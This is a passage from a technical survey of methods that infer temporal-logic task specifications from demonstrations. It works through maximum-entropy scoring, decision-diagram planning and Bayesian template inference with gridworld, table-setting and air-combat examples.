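| 5 of 5 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.91 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 3 of 5 | 1.14 | 0.38 | 0.02 |

A strict specification that four of five demonstrations satisfy can score higher (1.91) than a looser one that all five satisfy (1.61). This is how the model allows for a demonstrator who sometimes fails. The specification "true", which accepts every trace, has p = q = 1 and scores 0.

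Rules that a random agent rarely breaks score poorly. If random actions avoid the lava 90% of the time, each demonstration that avoids it adds only 0.11 nats, and it takes 29 demonstrations to make "avoid lava" twenty times as probable as "true". The drying rule has the same problem, since a random agent rarely charges and so rarely charges wet. Suppose random actions complete the plain task (charge, avoid lava) 5% of the time and charge wet in half of those successes. If no other random trace broke the drying rule, the rule alone would have q = 0.975 and score 0.025 nats per demonstration. Adding it to the plain task halves q from 0.05 to 0.025, which adds 0.69 nats per demonstration. A learner that already knows part of the task therefore learns the rest much faster if it scores the known and new parts together.

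Five demonstrations give only a crude estimate of p, and Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues later suggested setting p by hand when there are only a few. Fixing p at 0.9 in the example changes the score from 3.0 to 2.9.

### Better than chance

Awkwardly, a specification and its opposite get the same score, because swapping one for the other replaces p and q with 1 − p and 1 − q, which leaves the score unchanged. In the example, "charge" has p = 1 and q = 0.05, "never charge" has p = 0 and q = 0.95, and both score 3.0 nats. Under the second hypothesis, the agent was trying not to charge and failed five times in a row, so consistent failure counts as much as consistent success.

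Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues therefore assume that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance. They give equal prior probability to every specification with p at least q, or equivalently λ at least zero, and probability zero to the rest, which rules out every candidate except "charge".

The symmetry arises because the learner estimates p separately for each hypothesis. If the learner had assumed in advance that the demonstrator succeeds 90% of the time, "never charge" would have scored ln(0.1/0.05) = 0.69 and lost to "charge" without any extra rule.

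The assumption is reasonable for a whole task but can be wrong for part of one. For example, a charger might be on the far side of a narrow path through lava. A random agent seldom gets near the path, so it might avoid lava 95% of the time, whereas a careful demonstrator who has to cross might slip in 10% of the time. The learner would then give "avoid lava" zero probability, although the demonstrator was trying to avoid it. "Charge and avoid lava" would still score well, because a random agent almost never manages both.

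### Computing the random satisfaction rate

Checking whether a demonstration satisfies a formula is quick, but q depends on every trace the agent might have produced. The simplest way to estimate q is to simulate a random agent many times and count how often it satisfies the formula. About 1,900 runs estimate a q of 0.05 with a typical error of 10%, which shifts the score by 0.1 nats. For a q of one in a million, the same accuracy takes about 100 million runs. Strict formulas therefore need the most runs, and they can also score highest.

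The alternative is to calculate q exactly by counting. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Rabe and Seshia (2019), in *A Model Counter's Guide to Probabilistic Systems*, explain how to turn such a probability into a count by replacing all the randomness with fair coin flips. In the windy gridworld, two flips pick one of the four moves, and five more decide the wind, which blows only if all five come up heads (probability 1/32). Ten steps use 70 flips. Every sequence of 70 flips is equally likely, so

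q = (number of sequences that lead to a satisfying trace) / 2⁷⁰.

Probabilities that can't be written as a fraction with a power of two as the denominator need one more step. For a one-in-three chance, the program flips two coins, ignores one of the four outcomes, and divides one count by another.

There are about 10²¹ sequences of 70 flips, so a program can't go through them one by one. Counting the solutions of a logical formula is in general *#P-complete*, which means that a fast method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method.

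Some cases can be much easier. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues use a *binary decision diagram*, a flowchart that tests the flips in order and merges any branches with the same future. For example, two histories that reach the same tile and monitor state at the same step have the same chance of success from then on. On an eight-by-eight grid with the three-state monitor for the drying rule, there are at most 64 × 3 = 192 combinations of tile and monitor state at each step, however many histories lead to them. The saving disappears when the world has very many states or the formula needs a monitor with a lot of memory.

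### Searching in order of implication

Because q takes the most computation, the search tries to compute it for as few formulas as possible. It does this by using implications between formulas. For example, every trace that satisfies "charge and avoid lava" also satisfies "charge", so the first formula can't have a higher q than the second or be satisfied by more of the demonstrations.

Now take two formulas, one of which implies the other, that are satisfied by exactly the same demonstrations. They have the same estimated p, so only q distinguishes them. The derivative of the score with respect to q is

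(q − p) / (q(1 − q)),

which is negative whenever q is below p. The score therefore falls as q rises, and the stricter formula always wins or ties. The paper's Lemma 2 prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its proof and the algorithm use the correct direction.

Among formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations, the learner therefore needs q only for those that no stricter formula in the group implies. If the 930 candidates formed a single chain, each implying the next, five demonstrations would divide them into at most six groups. A binary search could find the first formula in each group, so the learner would need at most six values of q.

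Real candidates form a branching network that runs from "false", which accepts nothing, to "true", which accepts everything. The algorithm starts at "false" and moves to progressively looser formulas, counting the demonstrations that satisfy each one. If one of a formula's immediate stricter neighbours has the same count, the algorithm moves on, because the same demonstrations must satisfy both and the neighbour scores at least as well. Otherwise it computes q and keeps the formula if its score is the best so far.

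The algorithm depends on which formulas imply which others. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues determined this with a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. They concede that this may be slow, but the work can run in parallel and doesn't depend on the dynamics, so the result can be reused on a new map with the same colours.

### The 2018 experiment

In the experiment, a robot is given the task of charging and avoiding lava, and has to learn from a person's five demonstrations that it must also dry off before charging. Each candidate combines the known task with one formula from a small grammar. The grammar builds formulas from the four colours with "not", "and", "since" and "implies", and puts "always so far" or "once" in front.

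The search took about 95 seconds and computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates, about 18%. Each exact value of q took 0.4 seconds on average. The search selected exactly the drying rule, in the past-time form given earlier.

This is one task on one small grid, and the researchers built the candidate list to contain the answer. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues objected that the method scores only the formulas in a hand-made pool, so its performance depends heavily on how the pool is built. The reviewer had seen an earlier experiment with two pools of 127 formulas, but the objection applies equally to the pool of 930.

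The same group has since replaced the path distribution with the causal model and the fixed list with a search over all automata. The 2018 method also assumes that the recordings are exact. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) allows for faulty sensors and lost data. For each recorded trace, its method generates the traces that differ from it in a few places, then searches for the smallest formula consistent with at least one trace in each group. Under this kind of uncertainty, the method recovered formulas closer to the true ones than leading alternatives did.

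### Memorising the demonstrations

A specification that every demonstration satisfies scores ln(1/q), so among such candidates the one with the smallest q wins. If the candidates are unrestricted, the winner is the memorising specification, which accepts only the observed traces. For five different ten-step demonstrations in a deterministic world with 4¹⁰ possible traces, the memorising specification has q = 5/4¹⁰ and scores 12.3 nats per demonstration, while a true task with q = 0.05 scores 3.0. More demonstrations help little, because about 52,000 traces satisfy the true task and the memorising specification keeps winning until the demonstrator has produced all of them.

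In the thesis, Vazquez-Chanlatte makes this objection to the model and concludes that the likelihood alone will overfit. The 2018 experiment did not overfit because no formula in its grammar could single out five particular traces. If the grammar had let the learner join any number of its formulas with "and", the best-scoring formula would have been the conjunction of everything that happened to be true of all the demonstrations, including coincidences.

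The usual prior in favour of short descriptions is a more general defence. Suppose each extra bit halves the prior probability, a penalty of 0.69 nats. A move takes two bits to write down, so listing five ten-step traces takes 100 bits, a penalty of 69 nats. The list gains only 61 nats in log-likelihood, so it scores below "true", which has almost no penalty and no gain. A formula with q = 0.05 that takes 20 bits to write has a penalty of 13.9 nats and gains 15, so it scores slightly above "true". With four demonstrations it would gain only 12 and score below "true".

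Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia call good priors essential for avoiding overfitting, but warn that a prior can overpower the structure that makes the search efficient. For example, a prior can break the rule of checking only the strictest formulas. Suppose the same five demonstrations satisfy two formulas, the stricter with q = 0.04 and the looser with q = 0.05. The stricter one gains 1.1 nats more in total. If it takes two more bits to write, a prior that penalizes length subtracts 1.4 nats from its score, so the best formula is the looser one, which the 2018 algorithm would never have scored.

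## Scoring formulas when the world is uncertain

Under the 2018 model, a failed attempt counts as evidence against the task even if the agent acted sensibly. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replaced that model's path distribution with the causal-entropy model, which assigns a probability to each of the agent's choices. Every choice in a demonstration then counts as evidence, even if the attempt fails.

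### A reward at the end of the trace

The soft Bellman recursion needs a reward that depends on the current state, but whether a trace satisfies a specification depends on the whole trace. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia therefore treat each history, meaning everything that has happened up to some step, as a state of its own. The agent earns nothing until the last step, τ, when it earns λ if the trace satisfies φ and 0 if it doesn't. The recursion becomes

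V(ξ) = λφ(ξ) if ξ is a complete trace,
V(ξ) = ln Σ exp Q(ξ, a) if it is not,
Q(ξ, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(ξ extended by a and s′),

and the probability of an action is still exp(Q − V). The payoffs of 1 and 0 that λ multiplies are only a convenience. Any two different payoffs lead to the same policy, because matching the average payoff amounts to matching the success rate.

The histories form a tree. The agent picks an action at each *decision node*, and the result of that action is random at each *chance node*. A program works backwards from the leaves, taking a softened maximum at each decision node and an average at each chance node. With four moves and two possible results for each, a ten-step tree has 8¹⁰ leaves, or about a billion, and a twenty-step tree has about 10¹⁸.

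The program also has to find the λ at which the modelled agent succeeds with probability p. The success rate rises steadily with λ, so the program can use bisection, repeatedly testing the middle of an interval and keeping the half that contains the target. Each test takes one pass over the tree. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation*, find the starting interval by doubling λ until it is large enough, and note that λ = 100 is nearly always enough for close to optimal behaviour.

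Once λ is fixed, the program can compare specifications by the probabilities that their policies give to the demonstrated actions.

### Compressing a two-step tree

Suppose an agent stands next to a charger in a strong wind. At each of two steps it can push towards the charger or wait, and a push succeeds if a fair coin lands heads. The task is to charge by the end of step 2. The full tree of two choices and two coin flips has 15 branching nodes and 16 leaves.

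The program can shrink the tree by merging identical subtrees. All 16 leaves are either a success or a failure, so two leaves are enough. The agent faces the same situation at step 2 whether it waited at step 1 or pushed and failed, so one copy of the step-2 subtree can replace three. After merging, the program can also drop any node whose two branches lead to the same place. The step-1 coin has no effect if the agent waited at step 1, and the second choice and second coin have no effect if it has already charged. Four branching nodes remain.

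| Node | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Push at step 1? | Heads at step 1? | Push at step 2? |
| Heads at step 1? | success | Push at step 2? |
| Push at step 2? | Heads at step 2? | failure |
| Heads at step 2? | success | failure |

This is a binary decision diagram, the structure that the 2018 method used for counting. Here the program runs the recursion on it, which requires a correction for the dropped nodes. A dropped coin changes nothing, because the average of two equal values is that value. A dropped choice does change the value, because

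ln(exp α + exp α) = α + ln 2.

Values in this recursion include the entropy of later choices. An agent that charges at step 1 still has a free choice at step 2, which adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the value. If the diagram skips k yes-or-no choices, the program adds k ln 2.

With λ = 4, an agent that hasn't charged at step 2 values a push at 0.5 × 4 = 2 and waiting at 0, so its node is worth ln(e² + 1) = 2.13 and it pushes 88% of the time. If the agent has charged, its node is worth 4 + 0.69 = 4.69. At step 1, a push is therefore worth 0.5 × 4.69 + 0.5 × 2.13 = 3.41 and waiting is worth 2.13, so the agent pushes 78% of the time. Without the correction, it would push 72% of the time. Vazquez-Chanlatte found that leaving the correction out did not qualitatively change the learning experiments in the thesis.

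This agent succeeds 66% of the time. If the demonstrator's competence is 70%, λ = 4 is too low and λ = 8, which gives 72%, is too high. Bisecting between them gives 70.2% at λ = 6 and 68.4% at λ = 5, and the search settles near λ = 5.89. No λ gives more than 75%, the success rate of an agent that always pushes, so a learner that assumed a competence of 90% could not fit a policy.

### Encoding the grid

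For the windy gridworld, the program uses the same seven bits per step as the counting method, but the agent chooses the two bits that pick its move, and the five wind bits are coin flips. Splitting the choice among four moves into two yes-or-no choices doesn't change the values, because the softened maximum of four numbers can be computed by taking the softened maximum of each pair and then of the two results. If the number of actions isn't a power of two, a third kind of leaf marks the bit patterns that match no action, and the recursion ignores those leaves.

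The bits are ordered by time step, and within each step the action comes before the coins. Another order might give a smaller diagram, but running the recursion on it could let the agent see a coin before choosing the action that should precede it, the same error as in the path distribution.

The program describes the dynamics and the task as logical formulas over the bits, makes small diagrams for these formulas, and combines them without building the full tree. To score a demonstration, it also needs coin flips that would have produced each recorded move. A SAT solver can find them, usually with little effort.

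Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia prove that the number of nodes in the diagram is at most

τ(log₂|A| + q) × 2^q × |A| × |S| × |S_φ|,

where |A| is the number of actions, q the number of coins per step, |S| the number of states in the dynamics, and |S_φ| the number of memory states in an automaton for the task. The first factor, τ(log₂|A| + q), is the number of bits. The rest bounds how many different subtrees can start at any one bit. Whatever matters about the past is contained in the agent's tile, the automaton's memory state, and the part of the current move that the program has already read.

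Doubling the length of the traces doubles the bound but squares the number of leaves in the tree. This linear growth in the bound assumes that the task needs no more memory as traces get longer. The drying rule meets that assumption, since it needs three memory states however long the trace is. An automaton can recognize any set of fixed-length traces, but in the worst case it has to store the entire trace and is as large as the tree.

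On the eight-by-eight grid with ten steps and the five-state monitor for the whole task, the bound is about 2.9 million nodes, but the actual diagram has 577. A programmer who already had the monitor could run the recursion without a decision diagram, over every combination of time step, tile, action and memory state. That is 10 × 64 × 4 × 5 = 12,800 combinations, about 22 times the number of nodes in the diagram. Most of the saving over the tree therefore comes from the small amount of memory the task needs. Building the diagram also produces the smallest representation without anyone having to work out the automaton first.

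### Six demonstrations

In a 2020 experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used an eight-by-eight grid on which the agent slips left with probability 1/32. The task is again to charge, avoid lava and dry off, now within ten steps. The learner receives six unlabelled demonstrations. Five satisfy the task, and in the sixth the agent keeps slipping left and runs out of time to dry off.

The researchers scored eight specifications, fitting λ separately for each so that the modelled agent succeeds as often as the demonstrations do. The last column of the table is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrations' probability under the specification to their probability under "true", which corresponds to random actions.

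| Specification | Nodes in the diagram | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Charge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't charge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava, charge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't charge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Charge, don't charge while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three rules | 577 | 27 |

The true task scores highest even though one of the six demonstrations violates it. Its score is 12 higher than the runner-up's, so the demonstrations are about 160,000 times as probable under the true task as under the runner-up. If the prior halves for every extra bit needed to write a formula, the runner-up would catch up only if the lava rule took more than 17 bits to write.

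"Avoid lava" scores far below "true", although all six demonstrations apparently kept off the lava (the sixth failed for lack of time). The 2018 score could not have produced this result, since it is never negative for a specification that the demonstrator satisfies at least as often as chance. "Avoid lava" probably scores so low because the demonstrators sometimes walked close to lava. Perfect success at avoiding lava pushes the fitted λ very high, and at λ = 100 a move with a 1/32 chance of ending in lava is worth about 3.1 less than a safe one. An agent with no other goal would make that move only about 4% as often as a safe one, but a demonstrator who also wants to charge has a reason to take the risk.

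The three rules score −22, 5 and −10 alone but 27 together. A search that discarded every rule scoring below "true" on its own would lose two of the three parts of the task.

The 2018 search was fast because the stricter of two formulas satisfied by the same demonstrations never scored lower. The table also shows that this rule no longer holds. All six demonstrations satisfy both "true" and "avoid lava", but "avoid lava", the stricter formula, scores 22 lower. A learner can therefore no longer skip the looser formulas. Building each diagram took between half a second and two seconds, so at 1.5 seconds each, the 930 candidates from the 2018 experiment would take about 23 minutes, not counting the time to fit λ.

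Vazquez-Chanlatte explains in the thesis why a strict specification can hurt when the world is uncertain. Removing traces from a specification makes the demonstrator's moves look like the only good ones, but adding traces makes those moves look less risky, so the best specification balances the two. This balance also gives some protection against memorising the demonstrations. Suppose a ten-step demonstration includes a slip at step 5, and a specification accepts only that trace. With λ = 10, the modelled agent has hardly any reason to make the move that came before the slip, because it can only succeed if it slips, which happens once in 32 tries. It makes the demonstrated move at step 5 about 26% of the time, against 25% for a random agent. The protection weakens if the demonstrations contain no slips or the learner lets λ grow without limit, so the learner still needs a prior.

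### One failed attempt

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also scored the example drawn at the start of their paper. Its only demonstration is a failed attempt, in which a downward wind carries the agent onto a red tile and it never reaches yellow. They used a horizon of 15 steps and a slip probability of 1/32, and fixed the competence at 0.9 for every task.

The causal model gives "reach yellow and avoid red" more than three times the likelihood of each of "avoid red", "reach yellow" and "true". A learner that started with equal belief in all four would now place more than half of its belief in the correct task. This is modest evidence, but it comes from a single trace that satisfies only "true" among the four.

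The 2018 model ranks the true task, "avoid red" and "reach yellow" together, last. Its relative log-likelihood is −3.17, compared with −2.83 for "avoid red" alone and −3.16 for "reach yellow" alone. These figures match the closed form only if the logarithms are base 2, which makes the demonstration about a ninth as probable under the true task as under random actions. The order also follows from the closed form. The multiplier for a violating trace is 0.1/(1 − q) here, and a stricter task has a smaller q and so a smaller multiplier. When the only demonstration fails, the 2018 model therefore always ranks a stricter task below a looser one that the trace also violates.

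### Larger worlds

These tests cover only two toy grids and at most eight specifications, all handwritten by the researchers and with the true one among them. They do not test a search, a prior, or demonstrations from people. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia name how to choose the candidates and the prior as the two main open questions, and they leave continuous dynamics and endless tasks to later work.

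The 2021 work on control improvisation tested the same kind of diagram on a harder planning problem, in which a program designs an unpredictable delivery drone to test another drone. The grids ranged from four by four to seven by seven, and the largest has 2,401 combinations of the two drones' positions. With horizons from 6 to 18 steps, the diagram's size grew roughly in proportion to the horizon, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the diagram's size. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, other researchers have since used the encoding to check properties of Markov chains, which have no agent making choices, and it noticeably outperformed leading tools on several standard benchmarks.

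Planning remains the slow step in inference. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues used the diagrams with a 15-step horizon. Their two learning runs took 542 and 353 seconds, most of it spent building a planner for each new candidate. They call for faster planners and planners that don't need a model of the dynamics, and the thesis suggests neural networks or tree search.

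One alternative is to estimate the soft values by sampling. *Planning in entropy-regularized Markov decision processes and games* (2026) analyses a method that draws a possible next state and estimates its value by drawing further states. The method allows a larger error at each level down, because a discount factor shrinks the effect of later steps. Specifications are difficult for such a method because their entire reward comes at the last step.

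Other planners drop some of the 2020 assumptions. *Entropy Rate Maximization of Markov Decision Processes under Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) handles endless tasks by convex optimisation, but it requires the agent to succeed with probability one, so it can't model a demonstrator who sometimes fails. *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) applies maximum causal entropy when the agent can't see the full state. It takes the temporal-logic task as given and learns a reward alongside it.

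Some researchers learn automata without modelling the agent's planning in this way. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata* (2024) argues that methods for inferring formulas generally need extensive knowledge of the robot's dynamics, and it instead builds an automaton from the order in which demonstrators reach sub-goals. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) counts how often each opening sequence occurs in the demonstrations, which may come from a different environment, and merges similar states. *LATMOS* (2025) learns a continuous version of an automaton directly from sensor readings. It requires successful demonstrations, so it could not have used the failed attempt in the drawing.

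## Bayesian inference over formula templates

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open which formulas a learner should consider and what prior it should use. Their score also needs a full model of the dynamics, which nobody has for a person laying a dinner table. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that doesn't need one. A template determines the candidate formulas, a short probabilistic program defines the prior, and the likelihood depends only on how many clauses a formula has and whether the demonstrations satisfy it. The output is a posterior over formulas.

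### The template

Every candidate joins clauses of three kinds with "and":

- *always* a, for a condition a that must hold throughout, such as keeping one's wrists away from the centrepiece;
- c → *eventually* w, for a subtask w that the agent must complete;
- c → (¬w₂ *until* w₁), for a pair of subtasks where w₁ must come before w₂.

In the last two, the truth of c is fixed before the agent starts. For example, if the menu includes dessert, the dessert spoon must go on the table. A person must list the candidate conditions and subtasks and write the function that turns raw measurements into propositions. The learner then infers which conditions, subtasks and pairs belong to the task.

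The template can't express the gridworld's drying rule, because c is fixed at the start and the agent gets wet on the way. Without c, the clause "¬yellow until brown" would require even a dry agent to visit a brown tile.

### Three priors over orders

The prior is a program that builds a formula from random choices. It includes each candidate condition and each subtask with probability 0.8, so a formula with a given clause starts out four times as probable as the same formula without it. This reverses the usual preference for short descriptions.

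Orders need more care, because the pairs must not contradict each other. Shah and colleagues wrote three alternative programs, each of which begins by shuffling the subtasks:

- The *single chain* requires the subtasks in exactly the shuffled order.
- The *set of chains* goes through the shuffled list and, after each subtask, starts a new chain with probability 0.3. Subtasks in different chains have no order between them.
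- The *forest* places the subtasks one at a time in a set of trees, and each subtask must come before everything below it in its tree. A new subtask joins an existing tree with a weight equal to the tree's size, or starts its own tree with a weight of 5. If it joins a tree, a draw of the same kind decides its place below the root.

Suppose the shuffle gives plate, small plate, bowl, fork, spoon. The set-of-chains program might continue the chain after the plate and after the small plate, then start a new chain after the bowl and another after the fork. The probability of these four choices is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 4.4%. The resulting formula has three order clauses: plate before small plate, small plate before bowl, and plate before bowl. The agent can place the fork and spoon at any time.

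The forest program can reach the same order from the same shuffle. The plate starts a tree, and the small plate joins it with probability 1/6. The bowl joins that tree, which now has two members, with probability 2/7. It then goes below the small plate rather than beside it with probability 1/6. The fork and spoon start their own trees with probabilities 5/8 and 5/9. Together these choices have a probability of 0.28%. If the bowl had gone beside the small plate, the plate would have to precede both, but the two could come in either order, which a set of chains can't express.

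| Prior | Possible orders, 5 subtasks | Possible orders, 8 subtasks | Average number of ordered pairs (of 10), 5 subtasks | Probability of no order at all, 5 subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single chain | 120 | 40,320 | 10 | 0 |
| Set of chains | 501 | 394,353 | 5.2 | 0.8% |
| Forest | 1,296 | 4,782,969 | 1.3 | 21% |

Shah and colleagues wrote the model in WebPPL, a language for programs that make random choices. Given observed data, WebPPL can infer which choices probably produced it. It samples the posterior by a random walk, as PolicyWalk does. They drew 10,000 samples and discarded the first 100.

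### Two likelihoods

The *complexity-based* likelihood gives a formula with N clauses a weight of 2ᴺ for each demonstration that satisfies it, so every extra clause doubles the weight. By an argument that goes back to Laplace, a learner that knows nothing else treats the 2ᴺ true-or-false combinations of the clauses as equally likely, so random behaviour would satisfy the whole formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. This is the size principle with 1/2ᴺ as a guess at the random satisfaction rate q. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2023) note in *Supervised Bayesian specification inference from demonstrations* that this likelihood coincides with the 2018 maximum-entropy estimator when the demonstrator is nearly perfect.

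The *complexity-independent* likelihood assigns probability 1 − ε to a demonstration that satisfies the formula and ε to one that violates it. It follows the psychologist Roger Shepard's work on generalisation. Among formulas that all the demonstrations satisfy, the posterior is proportional to the prior.

In the complexity-based likelihood, ε is also the weight of a violated formula. The printed setting is

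ε = 4 × log 2 × (the largest number of clauses the template allows).

With five conditions, four subtasks and six pairs, this gives 41.6, which makes sense as a penalty on the logarithm of the weight. A satisfying demonstration adds 15 × ln 2 = 10.4 to the log-score of a 15-clause formula and a violating one subtracts 41.6, so one violation cancels four satisfactions, as Shah and colleagues say they intended. The number does not make sense as the weight itself. It is more than 2⁵ = 32, so a demonstration would support a formula it violates more than a five-clause formula it satisfies. In the other likelihood, it would make 1 − ε negative.

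Both likelihoods can be computed by checking each formula against each trace, without the dynamics or a planner. But the fair-coin assumption, that each clause holds by chance half the time, can be far off. If a random agent avoids lava 90% of the time, five demonstrations that avoid it should raise the odds of a lava rule over no rule by a factor of 1.7, but the complexity-based likelihood raises them by a factor of 32. Clauses can also imply one another. A chain of eight subtasks has 28 ordered pairs, so its likelihood gains a factor of 2²⁸, or 268 million, per demonstration, even though a random ordering of the eight subtasks would match the chain one time in 40,320.

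Like the 2018 maximum-entropy score, the learner also doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, so it can't distinguish bad decisions from bad luck. A NeurIPS reviewer of the 2018 paper asked how the method would behave with random transitions, and none of the experiments tests this. The method assumes that every trace is a success, though ε allows for a few exceptions.

### Points of interest and threats

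The 2018 experiments began with a simulated agent that visits points of interest and avoids five threats, whose positions change each time. The researchers measured the similarity of two formulas as the number of clauses they share divided by the number of clauses in either.

In one scenario the agent visits four points in a fixed order. Using the single-chain prior, the learner recovered the full task better with the complexity-based likelihood, and the posterior narrowed to fewer formulas as demonstrations accumulated. With the complexity-independent likelihood, the posterior did not narrow. To see why, suppose five demonstrations satisfy all 15 clauses and have settled the order. Nine clauses (five threats and four points) remain uncertain, which leaves 512 formulas. Under the complexity-independent likelihood, the full formula keeps only its prior share, 0.8⁹, or 13%. Under the complexity-based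 one, the odds for each clause are 4 × 2⁵ = 128 to 1, and the full formula gets 93%.

In another scenario, points 1, 3 and 5 have a fixed order and points 2 and 4 are free. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both the set-of-chains and the forest priors. In the manuscript of the supervised paper, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019) added a scenario with five points and no required order, where the true formula was the most probable with ten or more demonstrations.

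With fewer demonstrations, chance would produce spurious rules. If the agent visits five points in random order, any given pair has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in the same order in all of five demonstrations. The five points form ten pairs, so an average of 0.6 accidental rules would appear, and including one in a formula multiplies the formula's likelihood by 32. With ten demonstrations, the average falls to 0.02.

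The forest prior produced more of these extra orders than the set of chains, and in the four-point scenario it failed to recover the exact task even with 30 demonstrations. Shah and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the forest prior towards longer chains. With the printed settings, however, the forest program starts with far fewer ordered pairs than the set of chains, as the table above shows. The extra orders may instead arise because a forest can represent more orders, and adding any clause that happens to fit the demonstrations raises the likelihood.

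On a desktop computer, sampling took an average of 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. The comparison method, TempLogIn, searches signal temporal logic formulas from short to long. With three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the three kinds of behaviour in the template. With five or ten clauses, it had not finished after 24 hours. However, TempLogIn's task was harder because it also has to infer the propositions, which the template method is given.

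### Setting a dinner table

Six people provided 71 demonstrations of laying a table with up to eight pieces, and a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. The true task has 12 clauses. The wrists must never come too close to the centrepiece, each piece the menu requires must reach its place, and the large plate, small plate and bowl must be placed in that order. With one condition and eight subtasks, the set-of-chains prior covers about 200 million formulas.

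Under the set-of-chains prior, the true formula was among the five most probable for every size of training set. Under the forest prior, the learner added ordering constraints that are not part of the task. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required the fork to go down before the spoon. The demonstrators departed from this order only four times, so it describes a real habit, but nobody intended it as a rule. The formula's similarity to the true one is still 12/13, or 92%, so a formula with a reported similarity of "over 90%" can contain a wrong rule.

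This result is hard to reconcile with the penalty. The fork rule adds ln 2 to the log-score in each of 67 demonstrations, a gain of 46, but with ε at 103, the four violations should subtract over 400. The rule could raise the total only if each violation subtracted less than about 12. Either the random walk had not reached the best formula after 10,000 steps, or the program used a much milder penalty than intended. Using the printed ε directly as a weight would have been mild enough, since each violation would then subtract only about 4.

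### Air-combat exercises

The supervised version of the method also accepts traces labelled as failures. For a formula with N clauses, all but one of the 2ᴺ combinations of true and false clauses violate it, so a failure has a weight of 2ᴺ/(2ᴺ − 1) under any formula it violates. This weight is 2 for a single clause and 1.001 for ten. A failure therefore counts heavily against formulas that would have accepted it but gives almost no evidence about which of the others is right.

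Shah and colleagues tested this on 24 simulated air-combat exercises, each with 18 friendly aircraft. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether each exercise achieved three objectives: winning air superiority, destroying a target within a time window, and losing no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The learner trained on 18 exercises and predicted the expert's verdict on the other six, in four rotations. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms.

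| Method | Air superiority | Target destroyed | Limited losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent neural networks (all four versions) | 0.533 | 0.533 | 0.481 |
| Template, set of chains | 0.674 | 0.712 | 0.877 |
| Template, forest | 0.674 | 0.676 | 0.877 |

The networks are a weak baseline because they tended to predict the most common verdict whatever the input, even on their own training data. The template method scored 0.959, 0.918 and 0.959 when it trained on all 24 exercises and predicted the same 24. Much of its apparent accuracy on air superiority therefore did not carry over to new exercises.

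Because the output is a formula, a person can read it and find its errors. The formula for the target objective correctly required the aircraft to hit the target, but also to shoot down every enemy. The formula for limited losses required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, which has no bearing on losses but often happened in successful missions. Both formulas conjoin whatever the successful missions had in common, and the 0.8 prior and the complexity-based likelihood both favour such conjunctions. The expert could delete the superfluous clauses, but would have to recognise them first.

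### Formulas that separate two sets of plans

Kim, Muise and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications for Contrastive Explanations*, start from two sets of traces and look for formulas that the first set satisfies and the second violates. Their program, BayesLTL, picks one of seven templates and joins several copies of it with "and". The templates are:

- always a;
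- eventually a;
- a holds for at most one unbroken stretch;
- a eventually becomes true and stays true;
- a until b;
- whenever a occurs, b follows later;
- a occurs only after b.

With 15 propositions, a template with two slots has 225 possible clauses and so 2²²⁵ possible conjunctions.

The prior multiplies a formula's probability by 0.7 for each additional clause, and a designer can set weights that favour certain templates or propositions. The likelihood gives each trace probability 0.99 if the formula classifies it correctly and 0.01 if it doesn't. No size principle is necessary, because a formula that accepts everything misclassifies the whole second set. Correcting one misclassified trace multiplies the likelihood by 99, which outweighs the prior's penalty for 12 extra clauses, so the prior gives limited protection against fitting a few odd traces.

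The sampler usually adds or removes one clause, but one time in five it draws a fresh formula from the prior, which lets it change template. In 2019, Kim and colleagues ran it for 2,000 steps per problem on six standard planning domains with 11 to 55 propositions. For each of 360 randomly chosen true formulas, a planner produced 20 traces that satisfy the formula and 20 that violate it. BayesLTL found several formulas per problem in 1.2 to 4.7 seconds, with average accuracies between 0.94 and 1.00. An exact solver by Daniel Neider and Ivan Gavran, which looks for the shortest formula that separates the two sets perfectly, hit a five-minute limit in 202 of the 360 cases. The solver isn't restricted to templates, so it searches a larger space.

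The researchers then moved some traces into the wrong set. With a quarter of the traces misplaced, the inferred formulas still classified more than 90% of the original traces correctly. Performance fell sharply once the proportion passed 40%. The exact solver failed whenever 10% or more were misplaced, because there may be no formula that separates such sets perfectly.

An expert had sorted 24 air-combat exercises into 16 successes and 8 failures. Within a second, BayesLTL found ten formulas that each misclassified one exercise (accuracy 0.96). One of these formulas required friendly losses to stay below a quarter and the strike aircraft never to be hit. BayesLTL could not find the expert's own rule, which combines different templates. Shah's template combines different kinds of clause, but it lacks patterns such as "whenever a occurs, b follows".

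### Later Bayesian work

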